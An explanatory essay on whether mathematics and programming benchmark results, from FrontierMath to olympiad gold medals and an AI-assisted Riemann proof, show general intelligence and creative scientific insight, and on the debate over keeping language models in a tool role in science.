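# Whether mathematics and programming benchmarks are a good proxy for general intelligence and creative scientific insight

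## The benchmarks, the terms and the question

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many of the best-known benchmarks test mathematics or programming. In November 2024 the leading language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solved fewer than 2% of the questions in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. By September 2026 the leading models solved nearly all the problems in its hardest tier, and AI systems had begun to settle famous open conjectures. Researchers disagree about what these results show about AI's abilities outside mathematics, especially scientific creativity.

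### What the tests contain

School contests are the easiest of these tests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) sets problems whose answers are whole numbers. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 problem in simplified wording. The task is to rotate the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° anticlockwise around the origin and find the point in the fourth quadrant where the old and new curves meet. Language models apply a rotation formula to the curve and solve the resulting fourth-degree equation. A quick student might notice that this rotation has the same effect on the parabola as a reflection in a line. The crossing point lies on that line, so the student only has to solve a quadratic.

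The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is much harder. Contestants write full proofs, and human graders mark each one from 0 to 7. The 2025 American olympiad, which matches the IMO in format and difficulty, included this problem. Cupcakes stand in a circle, and each of n people gives every cupcake a score. Each person can divide the circle into n runs of neighbouring cupcakes so that every run is worth at least 1 by that person's scores. Contestants had to prove that there is a way to hand out the cupcakes, uncut, so that everybody's share is worth at least 1 to them.

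FrontierMath goes beyond school material. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) described the original set as hundreds of unpublished problems, written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. The answers are large numbers or other complicated objects, so a script can check them and a guess has less than a 1% chance of success. One of the easier public samples, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, is to count the nonzero solutions of x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 in a finite number system with 5¹⁸ elements (about 3.8 trillion), treating solutions that differ only by scaling as one. Trying every combination would take far too long. In the reference solution, a computer finds 6, 26 and 126 solutions in the systems with 5, 25 and 125 elements, and a deep theorem about how such counts grow then gives the answer, 5¹⁸ + 6·5⁹ + 1. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers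 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

Programming contests, such as the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), work similarly. In a typical task, contestants write a program that takes a map of cities with a toll on each road and finds the cheapest route through a given list of cities. Judges then run the program on maps the contestants haven't seen, with a time limit of a few seconds for each.

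SWE-bench is closer to a programmer's job. Its tasks are real bug reports from open-source Python projects. In one of them, a user of Astropy, a library for astronomers, complained that a function gave wrong results when one mathematical model sat inside another. The AI system receives the report and the project's whole code, finds the fault and edits the files, and the project's tests then show whether the repair works. The correct fix changes a single line. Most of the difficulty lies in finding it. (Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, has since weakened the most popular version of this benchmark.)

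### Scores from 2024 to 2026

When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues gave six leading models ample thinking time and a Python environment, and none scored above 2%. A few months later, OpenAI reported 32% for its small model o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025, recounts that Epoch AI measured 11% for the same model. OpenAI's higher score probably came from much longer reasoning time and a stronger harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act during a test. Scores reported without those details are hard to compare, including most of the figures below.

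Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* (2025) describes a contest at MIT in which eight teams, made up of about forty specialists and strong undergraduates, had four and a half hours to answer 23 of the benchmark's questions. The average team solved 19%, and 35% of the questions were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%.

By July 2025, AI models had little room for improvement on school mathematics contests with short answers. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 88% on three of them combined. It did much worse on proofs. Independent graders gave it 12% on that summer's IMO, or 21% with a better prompt. OpenAI and Google announced that their unreleased systems had scored 83% on the same IMO, enough for a gold medal. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI scored 100% at the 2025 ICPC, a programming contest.

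Scores stayed low longest on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 2% for Grok 4 in July 2025 and 19% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro late that year. Between those two results, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, a record at the time, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026.

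In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the group corrected twelve of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and dropped seven. A model could have lost points on those nineteen even if its mathematics was correct, so some of the jump that followed may be due to better questions. On the new version, Claude Fable 5, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, scored 88% that month and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%, which is one miss on the 41 private problems now in Tier 4. LLM Reference's leaderboard, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, lists an Epoch AI run of 29 September in which GPT-6.1 Sol got every problem right. This is saturation,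 the point at which top models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### Why mathematics and code came first

Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that in 2021 OpenAI's researchers celebrated a model that scored 55% on a primary-school arithmetic test. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Much of what happened next depended on computers being able to check whether a mathematical answer is right.

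Developers can train a model to solve problems in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate solutions written by people or other models. This requires a supply of good solutions, and training does not directly reward the model for finding a different method. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and an automatic check compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to accepted answers. Nobody has to write out the reasoning, and developers can use this method on a very large number of problems.

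Chollet and colleagues argue that, as of 2025, AI could reliably automate a kind of task if the training text covered the necessary knowledge and the task gave feedback that a machine could verify. Contest mathematics and programming meet both conditions. A historical argument or a business plan may meet the first but seldom the second.

Proofs in ordinary language were awkward for the same reason, and Epoch AI's Grok 4 report gives this as the likely cause of the weak olympiad results of early 2025. Lean, a programming language, removes much of the difficulty. A mathematician or a model writes both a statement and its proof as code, and a computer checks every step. A proof that passes is correct, and the pass can serve as a training reward. Lean cannot check whether the coded statement matches the intended question, or whether the question was worth asking.

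### Proxies and how they fail

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of one that is harder to measure. Universities use exam grades this way when they select students for research. A benchmark score becomes a proxy when someone treats it as evidence of an ability broader than the tasks it covers. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

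A proxy can fail because it never tracked its target, and *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that this was true of the scores of early 2025. Its author, a former IMO silver medallist, had expected a model that scored 25–32% on FrontierMath to do well on olympiad proofs, but o3-mini did worse on a Hungarian school competition than the author had done in ninth grade. The essay attributes this to the format, because writers of contest problems find it surprisingly hard to make a question creative when the answer has to be a number, and many such questions therefore reward careful calculation. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, replied that the comparison was not quite fair, since the high-scoring runs had used far more reasoning time than the public could get. Unreleased systems reached gold-medal level a few months later, which also suggests that the gap between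 answers and proofs was short-lived. Still, for a while a good FrontierMath score was very weak evidence of skill at proofs, even though that skill is closely related to the one it measured.

A proxy can also track its target at first and stop once people optimise for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, observes that AI laboratories optimise against known benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that human intelligence testing lacks. FrontierMath was a particular concern because OpenAI paid for its development and could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the first version, with solutions. The evidence that leaked problems inflated scores is weak. GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 over two runs, and five of those eight were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI. Eight is a tiny sample, but Claude Fable 5's score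 of 88% is also evidence against leakage, because Anthropic never had OpenAI's access. Heavy practice on similar problems could still raise the benchmark score more than it improves anything else, and neither result tests for this.

### Three meanings of general intelligence

One way to define general intelligence is as breadth across human abilities. In Krakauer's summary, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) means matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They built on a standard theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities, such as stored knowledge and reasoning with new material. By this definition, a system that excels at mathematics has shown only some of the abilities AGI requires.

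François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, including solving problems the system wasn't designed or trained to solve. By this definition, high skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. Another definition, common in the industry, is the practical one that a system is generally intelligent if it can do an expert's work at a computer.

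One model can meet one of these and miss another. At Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman declared the AGI era, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that Chollet's organisation built with his definition in mind. The same announcement gave Astra 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. So by the best available test of Chollet's definition the model had arrived, while a large share of the office work remained undone. (OpenAI compared these last two scores with other models and not with people, so the distance from a human expert is unclear.)

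*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) separates two ideas, generality and realism. Generality is the average of a model's performance over all the tasks of interest. Realism supposes that performance on every task derives from a hidden trait, "intelligence", through a different function for each task. Dhar and colleagues favour generality and think the hidden trait is unnecessary. The choice matters for interpreting mathematics benchmarks. If such a trait exists, a mathematics score carries information about it and therefore about performance in biology. Without the trait, or some other link between the tasks, the score is one entry in the average and gives no information about the others.

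### Creative insight

Creative insight here means producing an idea that is new, valuable and not a routine application of known methods. Contest problems require some of it. Epoch AI's Grok 4 report lists three things that make the harder olympiad problems hard: abstraction, creativity (coming up with something new instead of applying background knowledge) and depth (the number of steps). It found little creativity in the models of 2025. One contest problem asks for the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. The official solution answers a similar question for triangles, then extends the result to rectangles and finally to the hexagon. Grok 4 set up coordinates and worked through a fourfold integral. Both solutions are correct, so they get the same score if only the answer is graded.

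Solving a problem, however ingeniously, is separate from choosing it, and people usually choose the problems before a benchmark exists. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems that were open as of August 2026 from a list of 652, judging them by interest and difficulty. A model then had to prove or disprove each one in Lean on a budget of $300. Astra solved two (3%), and four other systems solved none. Because Bloom selected for difficulty, the drop from 97.6% does not isolate the effect of having no known answer. It does show that scores can differ widely between two sets of assigned problems, and neither set tests whether a model can choose problems as Bloom did.

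Forming a new concept is also different from recognising that a known one applies. One public FrontierMath sample problem requires a polynomial of degree 19 with unusual properties, and its solution uses a theorem from 1911 and groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. A solver has to see that groups are relevant, whereas Évariste Galois, who used them around 1830 to explain why some equations have no general formula, had to arrive at the concept itself. The Grok 4 report acknowledges that available tests could not measure the ability to make interesting conjectures, generalise known results or transfer a technique to a field that looks unrelated.

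### The two views

Two positions recur in the debate. The first is a claim about what the scores measure and the second is partly advice about how to organise research, so they are not exact opposites.

The proxy view is that strong results in mathematics and programming reflect a broad ability to solve new problems creatively. If this is true, models that improve at mathematics should also improve at other sciences, including on problems unlike any in their training.

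The tool view is that language models should do bounded tasks in science while people choose the questions and judge the answers. Some of its supporters think the models' skill is narrower than the scores suggest, and others want people to keep making those decisions however capable the models become.

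## The argument that contest results show broad creative ability

In October 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown, that a model able to win gold at the IMO would surely be AGI, because olympiad problems demand so much creative problem-solving. Sanderson replied, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson (3Blue1Brown)*, that he would be very impressed, but that gold would be "another one of those boxes", a historic moment like the computer victories at chess and Go. Patel later summed this up as one more benchmark. It seemed to Sanderson that different obstacles kept AI from taking over people's jobs, such as making connections over long periods and understanding somebody's perspective. This surprised Patel. He said that some olympiad problems can be solved only by seeing that they are equivalent to something that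 looks quite different, and then carrying the idea through a fifty-step proof, and he thought a lot of valuable work surely depended on that skill.

Patel's intuition is the core of the proxy view, and it can be laid out in four steps:

1. Problem-setters write contest problems so that memorised methods fail.
2. Solving them therefore takes search, analogy and invention.
3. The systems that now solve them are general-purpose models, not programs built for mathematics.
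4. The same ability should therefore appear in other kinds of work.

### How far training goes

Sanderson returned to the question in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*. He agreed that problem-setters try to defeat preparation, but said that contestants can still train for much of the olympiad. British contestants give a small example in a diary hosted by the IMO Register (2023). They describe one of the candidate problems for the previous year's exam, in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), as well known because a training camp in Hungary had presented it.

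*MathArena* (2025) tests models on contests as soon as they come out, which rules out memorised answers but not memorised techniques. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) examined the 2025 IMO problems with this in mind. OpenAI's and Google's systems had both solved the same five of the six problems, and Epoch AI judged that those five mostly rewarded doing the obvious thing. The hardest of the five concerns functions f on the positive whole numbers such that f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). Because the condition holds for every a and b, a solver can substitute values freely, and trying prime numbers leads to the solution.

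The sixth problem was different. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column is left uncovered. The naive guess is 4048, but there is an arrangement with far fewer tiles, and no model found it. So the models won gold in 2025 without solving the problem that best fits the idea of a test that can't be prepared for.

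It also doesn't follow that anything that solves a problem has ingenuity just because people need ingenuity to solve it. Geometry is the clearest example. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialist systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. Sanderson recalls that the geometry problem took nineteen seconds and attributes this to brute force. That is a slight simplification, since the geometry system also used a language model to suggest additions to the diagram. *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2024) solves the same problem by adding one well-chosen point to the figure, which removes the need to work with two awkward midpoints. A person needs some ingenuity to think of that point, but a program can try a great many points.

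### A snail, 2,022 monsters and three attempts

AI systems took longest to succeed at combinatorics. Both problems that DeepMind's systems failed in 2024 were combinatorial, and Sanderson thinks the systems would have won gold if one of the two had been another geometry question. One of them was as follows.

A snail called Turbo wants to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. There are 2,022 hidden monsters, one in every row except the first and the last, with no two in the same column. Turbo moves one cell at a time, in any direction except diagonally. If it meets a monster, it goes back to the top row and starts a new attempt, remembering every cell it has visited. How many attempts does it need to be certain of getting across?

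The answer is three attempts, and it would be the same on a much larger grid. The obvious plan of walking straight down one column after another could take 2,023 attempts, because exactly one column has no monster.

Two attempts are not enough. Turbo might hit a monster as soon as it enters the second row. On the next attempt it has to enter the third row through a different column, and it might hit a monster there too. The solver finds this argument by imagining an opponent who puts each monster in the worst possible place, a technique olympiad students learn early in their training.

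To succeed in three attempts, Turbo spends the first walking along the second row until it finds that row's monster. Suppose the monster isn't at either end. No column holds two monsters, so the rest of that column is safe, and Turbo only has to get underneath the monster. It can go down to the third row on either side of the monster and then step across. The third row's single monster can't block both routes, so if one fails, Turbo takes the other.

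If the first monster is at the end of its row, say on the left, there is only one way round it, and a second monster may be in the way. Turbo now goes down a diagonal staircase, alternating one cell right and one cell down, starting beside the first monster. Turbo either reaches the bottom or meets a second monster, in which case the rest of the second monster's row is safe. On the third attempt, Turbo follows the staircase to the row above the second monster, steps down to the left of it, walks left to the edge and goes down the edge column, which is clear below the first monster because no column has two monsters.

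Splitting the problem into cases and using the rule of one monster per row and column are routine. The creative step is to look for a monster on purpose, because finding one guarantees that the whole column below it is safe, though a contestant would naturally think of it as a wasted attempt. The staircase is the other idea that is hard to attribute to training. Chen, who helped grade the problem, reports in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), on the vEnhance blog, that the mark scheme gave one point for the idea in the easy case and one for the idea in the hard case, and that most scripts scored 0, 1 or the full 7. Contestants who found the idea for the hard case seem to have finished the proof almost every time, as one would expect if the insight was the hard part.

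Sanderson describes an unnamed olympiad problem that sounds very much like this one. AI failed it, as did many strong students and Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. The contest setting suggests an elegant strategy that isn't optimal, so attempts to prove it optimal fail. Sanderson suspects that someone given the problem as a brain-teaser on the street would do better. If so, training made this problem harder, and solving it is much better evidence of creativity than solving the divisibility problem of 2025.

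Yet he also points out that software can escape its habits somewhat mechanically. A developer can start several copies of a model with different instructions, one to prove a claim and another to refute it, and wipe the memory of any copy that gets stuck. People can't do this to themselves. An idea found this way can still count as creative insight.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose models did not do the solving in 2024. DeepMind's silver-medal systems that year used specialist formal languages (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company replaced them a year later with a version of its general model, Gemini. OpenAI's Alexander Wei credited his company's 2025 result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, in a statement reprinted by the programmer Simon Willison. However, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google's model received past solutions and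 general hints about olympiad problems.

The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned perfect scores at the summer 2026 olympiad, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model that also writes code and office documents, describes four attempts at each of the six problems without any tools. A panel of three other models accepted all 24 proofs, and human experts gave full marks to the six they checked. The olympiad sets combinatorics every year, so within weeks of Sanderson's interview models could solve the last kind of problem they had struggled with. A gold-medal score had also become cheap, as Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports.

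These results settle Patel's original question, at least if AGI means being able to do most people's jobs. Opus 5 scored 26% on AutomationBench, the test of professional tasks, according to the same system card. Patel conceded in 2026 that Sanderson had been right.

Olympiad results from general-purpose models don't settle whether part of the ability carries over to other subjects. "General-purpose" describes what people can use a model for, and the model's olympiad score may still come from an enormous amount of practice on mathematics. Only experiments that train models on one subject and test them on another can measure this transfer directly.

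People sometimes cite human careers as evidence that contest skill doesn't carry over even to mathematical research, but this evidence against the proxy view is weaker than it first looks. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* (2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard, who arrived at Cambridge as a student with an IMO gold medal but was in no position to help the researchers there. Riehl herself didn't make the American team and still became a professor. But Buzzard became a professor too, and much of what an eighteen-year-old medallist lacks is knowledge of the field, which language models already have.

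### Connecting fields and building new ones

In the 2026 interview, Patel asked whether a model could solve one of the most famous open problems and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs. Sanderson replied that it depends on what the solution looks like. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the interesting zeros of a certain function all lie on one straight line, and which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

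A solution to the Riemann hypothesis might connect two existing fields. In the early 1970s the number theorist Hugh Montgomery was studying the spacing between pairs of zeros of the Riemann zeta function. If u is the distance between two zeros, measured in average gaps, Montgomery's formula for how often that distance occurs is 1 − (sin πu / πu)². Montgomery happened to talk to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who knew the expression from work on random matrices, which physicists use to model the energy levels of atomic nuclei. That conversation started a long exploration of what mathematicians could learn about one subject from the other.

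Or a solution might need a new body of concepts. Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A child can understand the statement, but the known proof depends on a link between elliptic curves and modular forms, two large theories that draw on centuries of work. Fermat could not have asked the question that led to the proof, because the objects in it did not exist yet. Sanderson calls such theories mountains and the links between them lightning bolts. (He also allows for a proof by sheer hard work, thousands of pages long and with no new theory in it.)

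Language models are well suited to lightning bolts, the insights that come from combining two different ideas. Montgomery needed a chance meeting with Dyson to connect number theory with nuclear physics, but a model's training text covers both fields, with a breadth no human expert has. Such an insight is also easy to pass on, because a specialist who is told which two ideas to combine can often do the rest. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly fits this pattern, since its human co-author says it grew out of combining two quite different ideas.

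It is a bit puzzling, then, that models took so long to produce such links. Sanderson suspects the cause is how they generate text. A model predicts a likely next word, and a discussion of number theory makes more number theory likely, so the valuable link to another field is an unlikely continuation. Patel puts more weight on training, and guesses that models improved because developers gave them problems that can only be solved by combining two fields.

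Sanderson argues that finding links between fields has little to do with most office work, since an AI system that edits poorly rarely does so because it missed a link between two subjects. He would be surprised, however, if a system could build the right new theory in mathematics and that ability did not spread to the rest of the economy. On this account, how strongly the proof of a famous theorem supports a claim of general ability depends on how the model found it, and a benchmark that records only success leaves out this most important information. Patel objects that the distinction between linking fields and building theories may be blurry. General relativity can be described as a link between special relativity and an existing branch of geometry, and hardly anyone would call it a lesser achievement for that.

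### Training on anything with a test

The strongest form of the proxy view does not depend on a theory of creativity. After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, wrote that its methods should generalise to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", a category in which he includes AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes him, also carries an argument against dismissing the result as a lucky choice of problem. The argument is that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long in advance, whereas AI might have solved earlier famous problems because they happened to suit it.

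Yudkowsky's claim is about the training method, while Patel's 2023 question was about the skill. If a model learned mathematics and got no better at chemistry, that would count against Patel's intuition. It would not count against Yudkowsky's claim if the same sort of training on chemistry problems, with good tests, made a model excellent at chemistry.

Written proofs give this argument some support. They are hard to check automatically, yet the systems of 2025 produced five without a logical gap, with one submission allowed for each. Epoch AI thought this reliability was the real achievement of that summer. Patel describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write such proofs, using a second model to grade them and a third to check the grading. So developers can sometimes build a test where none existed.

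Patel qualifies Yudkowsky's claim by arguing that a test alone isn't enough. It is easy to check whether an online order has gone through, yet models learned to use websites more slowly than they learned mathematics. Patel attributes this to mathematics and code also being "grindable". A developer can copy a software project a thousand times, let the model attempt the same change in every copy, and see which choices led to success. This is harder with websites, because shops block automated visitors and copying whole sites is laborious. A new business or a day's trading can't be replayed at all, because conditions will have changed by the second attempt. Better simulators would ease this limit, as would models that learn from fewer attempts.

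### Work without a quick test

The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that much of the most valuable work can't be tested soon enough to train on the result. Patel's example is Galois's work on groups. Niels Abel had already proved in the 1820s that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, so a reward for solving the open problem would have gone to Abel. Galois's concept proved more valuable in the long run, but reviewers rejected his papers, with some reason, because the argument was incomplete and hard to follow. Joseph Liouville recognised their worth in the 1840s, after Galois's death, and Camille Jordan worked out something like the modern theory around 1870. Physicists used it to predict quarks another century later. Patel drew a similar lesson about science in general from the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Terence Tao*.

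Even modest tasks can be hard to check. Patel mentions that the researcher Andy Matuschak and a collaborator tried to get models to write good flashcards, using elaborate prompts, reinforcement learning and other methods, with disappointing results. A good card has to bring the right detail to mind three months after the reader wrote it down, and no quick check measures that. A second model is a limited judge too. Sanderson thinks models can tell a mediocre student essay from a good one but can't tell the good one from something people would choose to read.

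None of this shows that AI can't be trained to do such work. Patel notes that people somehow recognise fruitful ideas, and he expects AI to do so eventually. Sanderson suggests rewarding compactness, so that if two theories prove the same results, the one that needs fewer and simpler concepts scores higher. Galois's work might then have scored higher than Abel's, but only after someone had written the theory out properly. A compact theory about something unimportant would also score well.

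## The argument for keeping language models in a tool role

Someone can accept every olympiad result and still want people to run science. Two claims support the tool view, and writers often conflate them. The capacity claim is that language models lack the understanding or judgement that discovery needs. The role claim is that people should choose the questions, judge the answers and take responsibility for them, even if models could do all of this well.

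Evidence of ability can refute the capacity claim. If someone holds that no language model can help to prove a famous conjecture, one such proof would show that they are wrong. But no proof, however hard the theorem, can show that a model should decide what mathematicians work on next. Similarly, an economist's ability to forecast better than any voter doesn't settle whether the economist should set taxes without an election.

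*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) is a typical example of how this argument mixes two claims. It concludes that the human part of mathematics is the capacity to judge, imagine and understand. This could mean that models can't do these things, or that mathematics is worth doing because people do them. A model with excellent judgement would refute the first claim but not the second.

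In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay from a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) asks readers to suppose, without having to believe it or want it, that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics. He then asks what mathematicians want from research, and calls evidence about AI's ability "orthogonal" to that question. His partial list of goals includes solving problems, building theories, understanding the world and training the next generation. In the past, these goals were achieved together, because whoever solved a hard problem usually invented a technique on the way, then taught it to students, who found other uses for it. A solved problem was therefore a good proxy for everything else mathematicians cared about, but Tao expects it to become a worse one as AI companies optimise for solved problems.

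Evidence about what language models can do still bears on the claim that they should remain tools. Some people defend the claim by arguing that scientists choose problems better than models do, and that defence fails if models become better at choosing. The other defences concern accountability, the right to set the direction of science, and what science is for. The help that people turn down by keeping models in a tool role also becomes more valuable as models improve.

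### Four positions

The fullest debate on the subject is in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal PNAS. Four groups of researchers each stated a position and then answered the others, at a time when GPT-4 was a leading model.

Eric Schulz's group compared a language model to a research assistant or doctoral student who is knowledgeable and useful but makes mistakes. Scientists already know how to work with such people. They check the results, cite the sources and take responsibility for what they publish, so the group saw no need for new rules. It cited a study in which 57.4% of researchers found GPT-4's comments on their own papers helpful or very helpful. Its main practical worry was that companies change their models without notice. It had once been unable to reproduce its own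 results while revising a paper, so it recommended open models.

Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West rejected the comparison between language models and people. They argued that a language model captures how words are distributed in text, not the information a reader gets from it, and that people can learn from a mistake and answer for it, whereas a tool just produces errors. For most scientific work they preferred a collection of small models, each with one job, because researchers can test, interpret and repair these more easily. They also argued that more papers need not mean more understanding. Making one more car a day is progress for a factory, but a scientific paper is a message between people who are trying to understand the world. Unlike their claim about what language models can capture, this argument would still apply to a model that never made an error.

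Marco Marelli's group took a middle position. It thought a ban would only drive researchers to use models in secret, and proposed principles of transparency, accountability and fairness instead. Under these principles, authors should name the model, explain what they used it for and, where possible, publish their prompts and the model's responses. The group wanted this disclosure to warn readers, because no author can fully trace where generated text came from. Authors should also decide, before they start, how they will check the output. On fairness, the group noted that the best models cost money and that their output mostly reflects rich Western societies.

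The purest version of the argument for a tool role comes from Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman, who welcomed AI into most scientific work but reserved two things for people, however capable the systems become. The first is choosing problems, which depends on values as well as data, and values change. Scientists no longer treat homosexuality as a disorder or study genetics through eugenics. Even if an AI system might match the values people hold today, Botvinick and Gershman would not want it to govern how those values develop. The second is understanding, because basic science aims at human knowledge of how nature works, while accurate predictions may be enough for an engineer. If a system can represent something that people can't fully grasp, they argued, scientists should still try to understand as much of it as they can.

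Schulz's group objected to the first of these reservations. Nobody knows in advance which directions will be fruitful, so they saw no reason to refuse help from a system with a record of choosing good topics. Botvinick and Gershman's answer depended on what "collaborator" means. A real collaborator, they argued, can prefer to work on something else, or solve a problem and not feel like explaining the solution. To treat a model this way, people would have to hold it accountable and so accept it as a kind of person, which would have consequences far beyond science.

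The two groups disagree less than they seem to. If a model proposed topics and scientists accepted nearly all of them, neither group would object much until the proposals conflicted with what people valued. Schulz's condition that the system has proved itself also requires people, at least at the start, to judge which of its past choices were fruitful.

### Capacity claims that have failed

Several claims about model capabilities in the PNAS exchange are out of date. Its introduction noted that the best models could not reliably multiply two four-digit numbers when asked for the answer directly. Marelli's group described the models' performance in logic and deduction as often poor and warned that it could lead scientists to false conclusions. Claude Opus 5's olympiad proofs, written without tools, are strong evidence that this description no longer fits the best models. So is the proof of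 the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with Claude, and two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed it a day after its release.

Bender's group expected purpose-built tools to beat language models at most scientific tasks. In olympiad mathematics this forecast proved wrong within a couple of years, when Google DeepMind replaced its specialist systems with a version of its general model. It has been more accurate elsewhere. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls AlphaFold the most prominent success of prediction in science. AlphaFold is a special-purpose system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and its public database covers more than 200 million proteins.

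Language models also still invent references. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) mention in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that a major preprint server now penalises authors who submit papers with made-up citations. A model can have this reliability problem and still be very good at finding proofs.

Some mathematicians have changed their minds about AI within months. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, traces the views of Hugo Duminil-Copin, the 2022 Fields medalist. In an interview published in December 2025, he described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026, he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

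Klowden and Tao wrote in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (March 2026) that a completely autonomous AI still could not resolve deep conjectures, but that AI might soon greatly help people resolve them. The Riemann proof confirms the prediction about helping people more clearly than it refutes the claim about autonomous AI, because Alpöge worked on it too. But OpenAI had announced in October that one of its models had solved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important stepping stone, which makes the claim about autonomous AI look doubtful.

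The claim that language models lack a capacity needed for research has since narrowed to the choice of questions. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a professor with 45 years in mathematics gives the example of MRI scans, which used to require lying still for half an hour or more. Young children could hardly do this without sedation. In the mid-2000s a few researchers showed that a computer can reconstruct the image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary, and scans became much shorter. The professor believes that today's AI could have sped up this work but would not have identified the right questions.

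Even King, who has built robot scientists and wants many more of them, thinks people are still better at recognising which questions are important and not merely tractable. He may well be right for now. The scanner example can't easily test this, because current models have read about the solution, but researchers have begun to measure research judgement directly. Given how the earlier claims fared, it would be risky to base the argument for a tool role on this one.

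### Copernicus, Kepler and slow feedback

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, Tao gave a reason to expect that scientific judgement will be harder to train than proof, starting with the example of the planets.

Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system in 1543. Ptolemy's rival theory, with the Earth at the centre, had been through more than a thousand years of corrections. Copernicus's theory was simpler, but in Tao's telling it predicted the positions of the planets much less accurately. It overtook Ptolemy's only after Kepler replaced its circles with ellipses, which he published in 1609. A judge who rewarded accurate predictions in 1550 would have rewarded the wrong theory, and would have gone on doing so for decades. (Tao may overstate the gap in accuracy, but the argument only needs Copernicus not to have been clearly ahead.)

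When Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, his idea failed a sensible test. His critics reasoned correctly that the stars should then appear to shift over the year, and nobody could see them shift. The stars do shift, but they are too far away for the naked eye to detect it.

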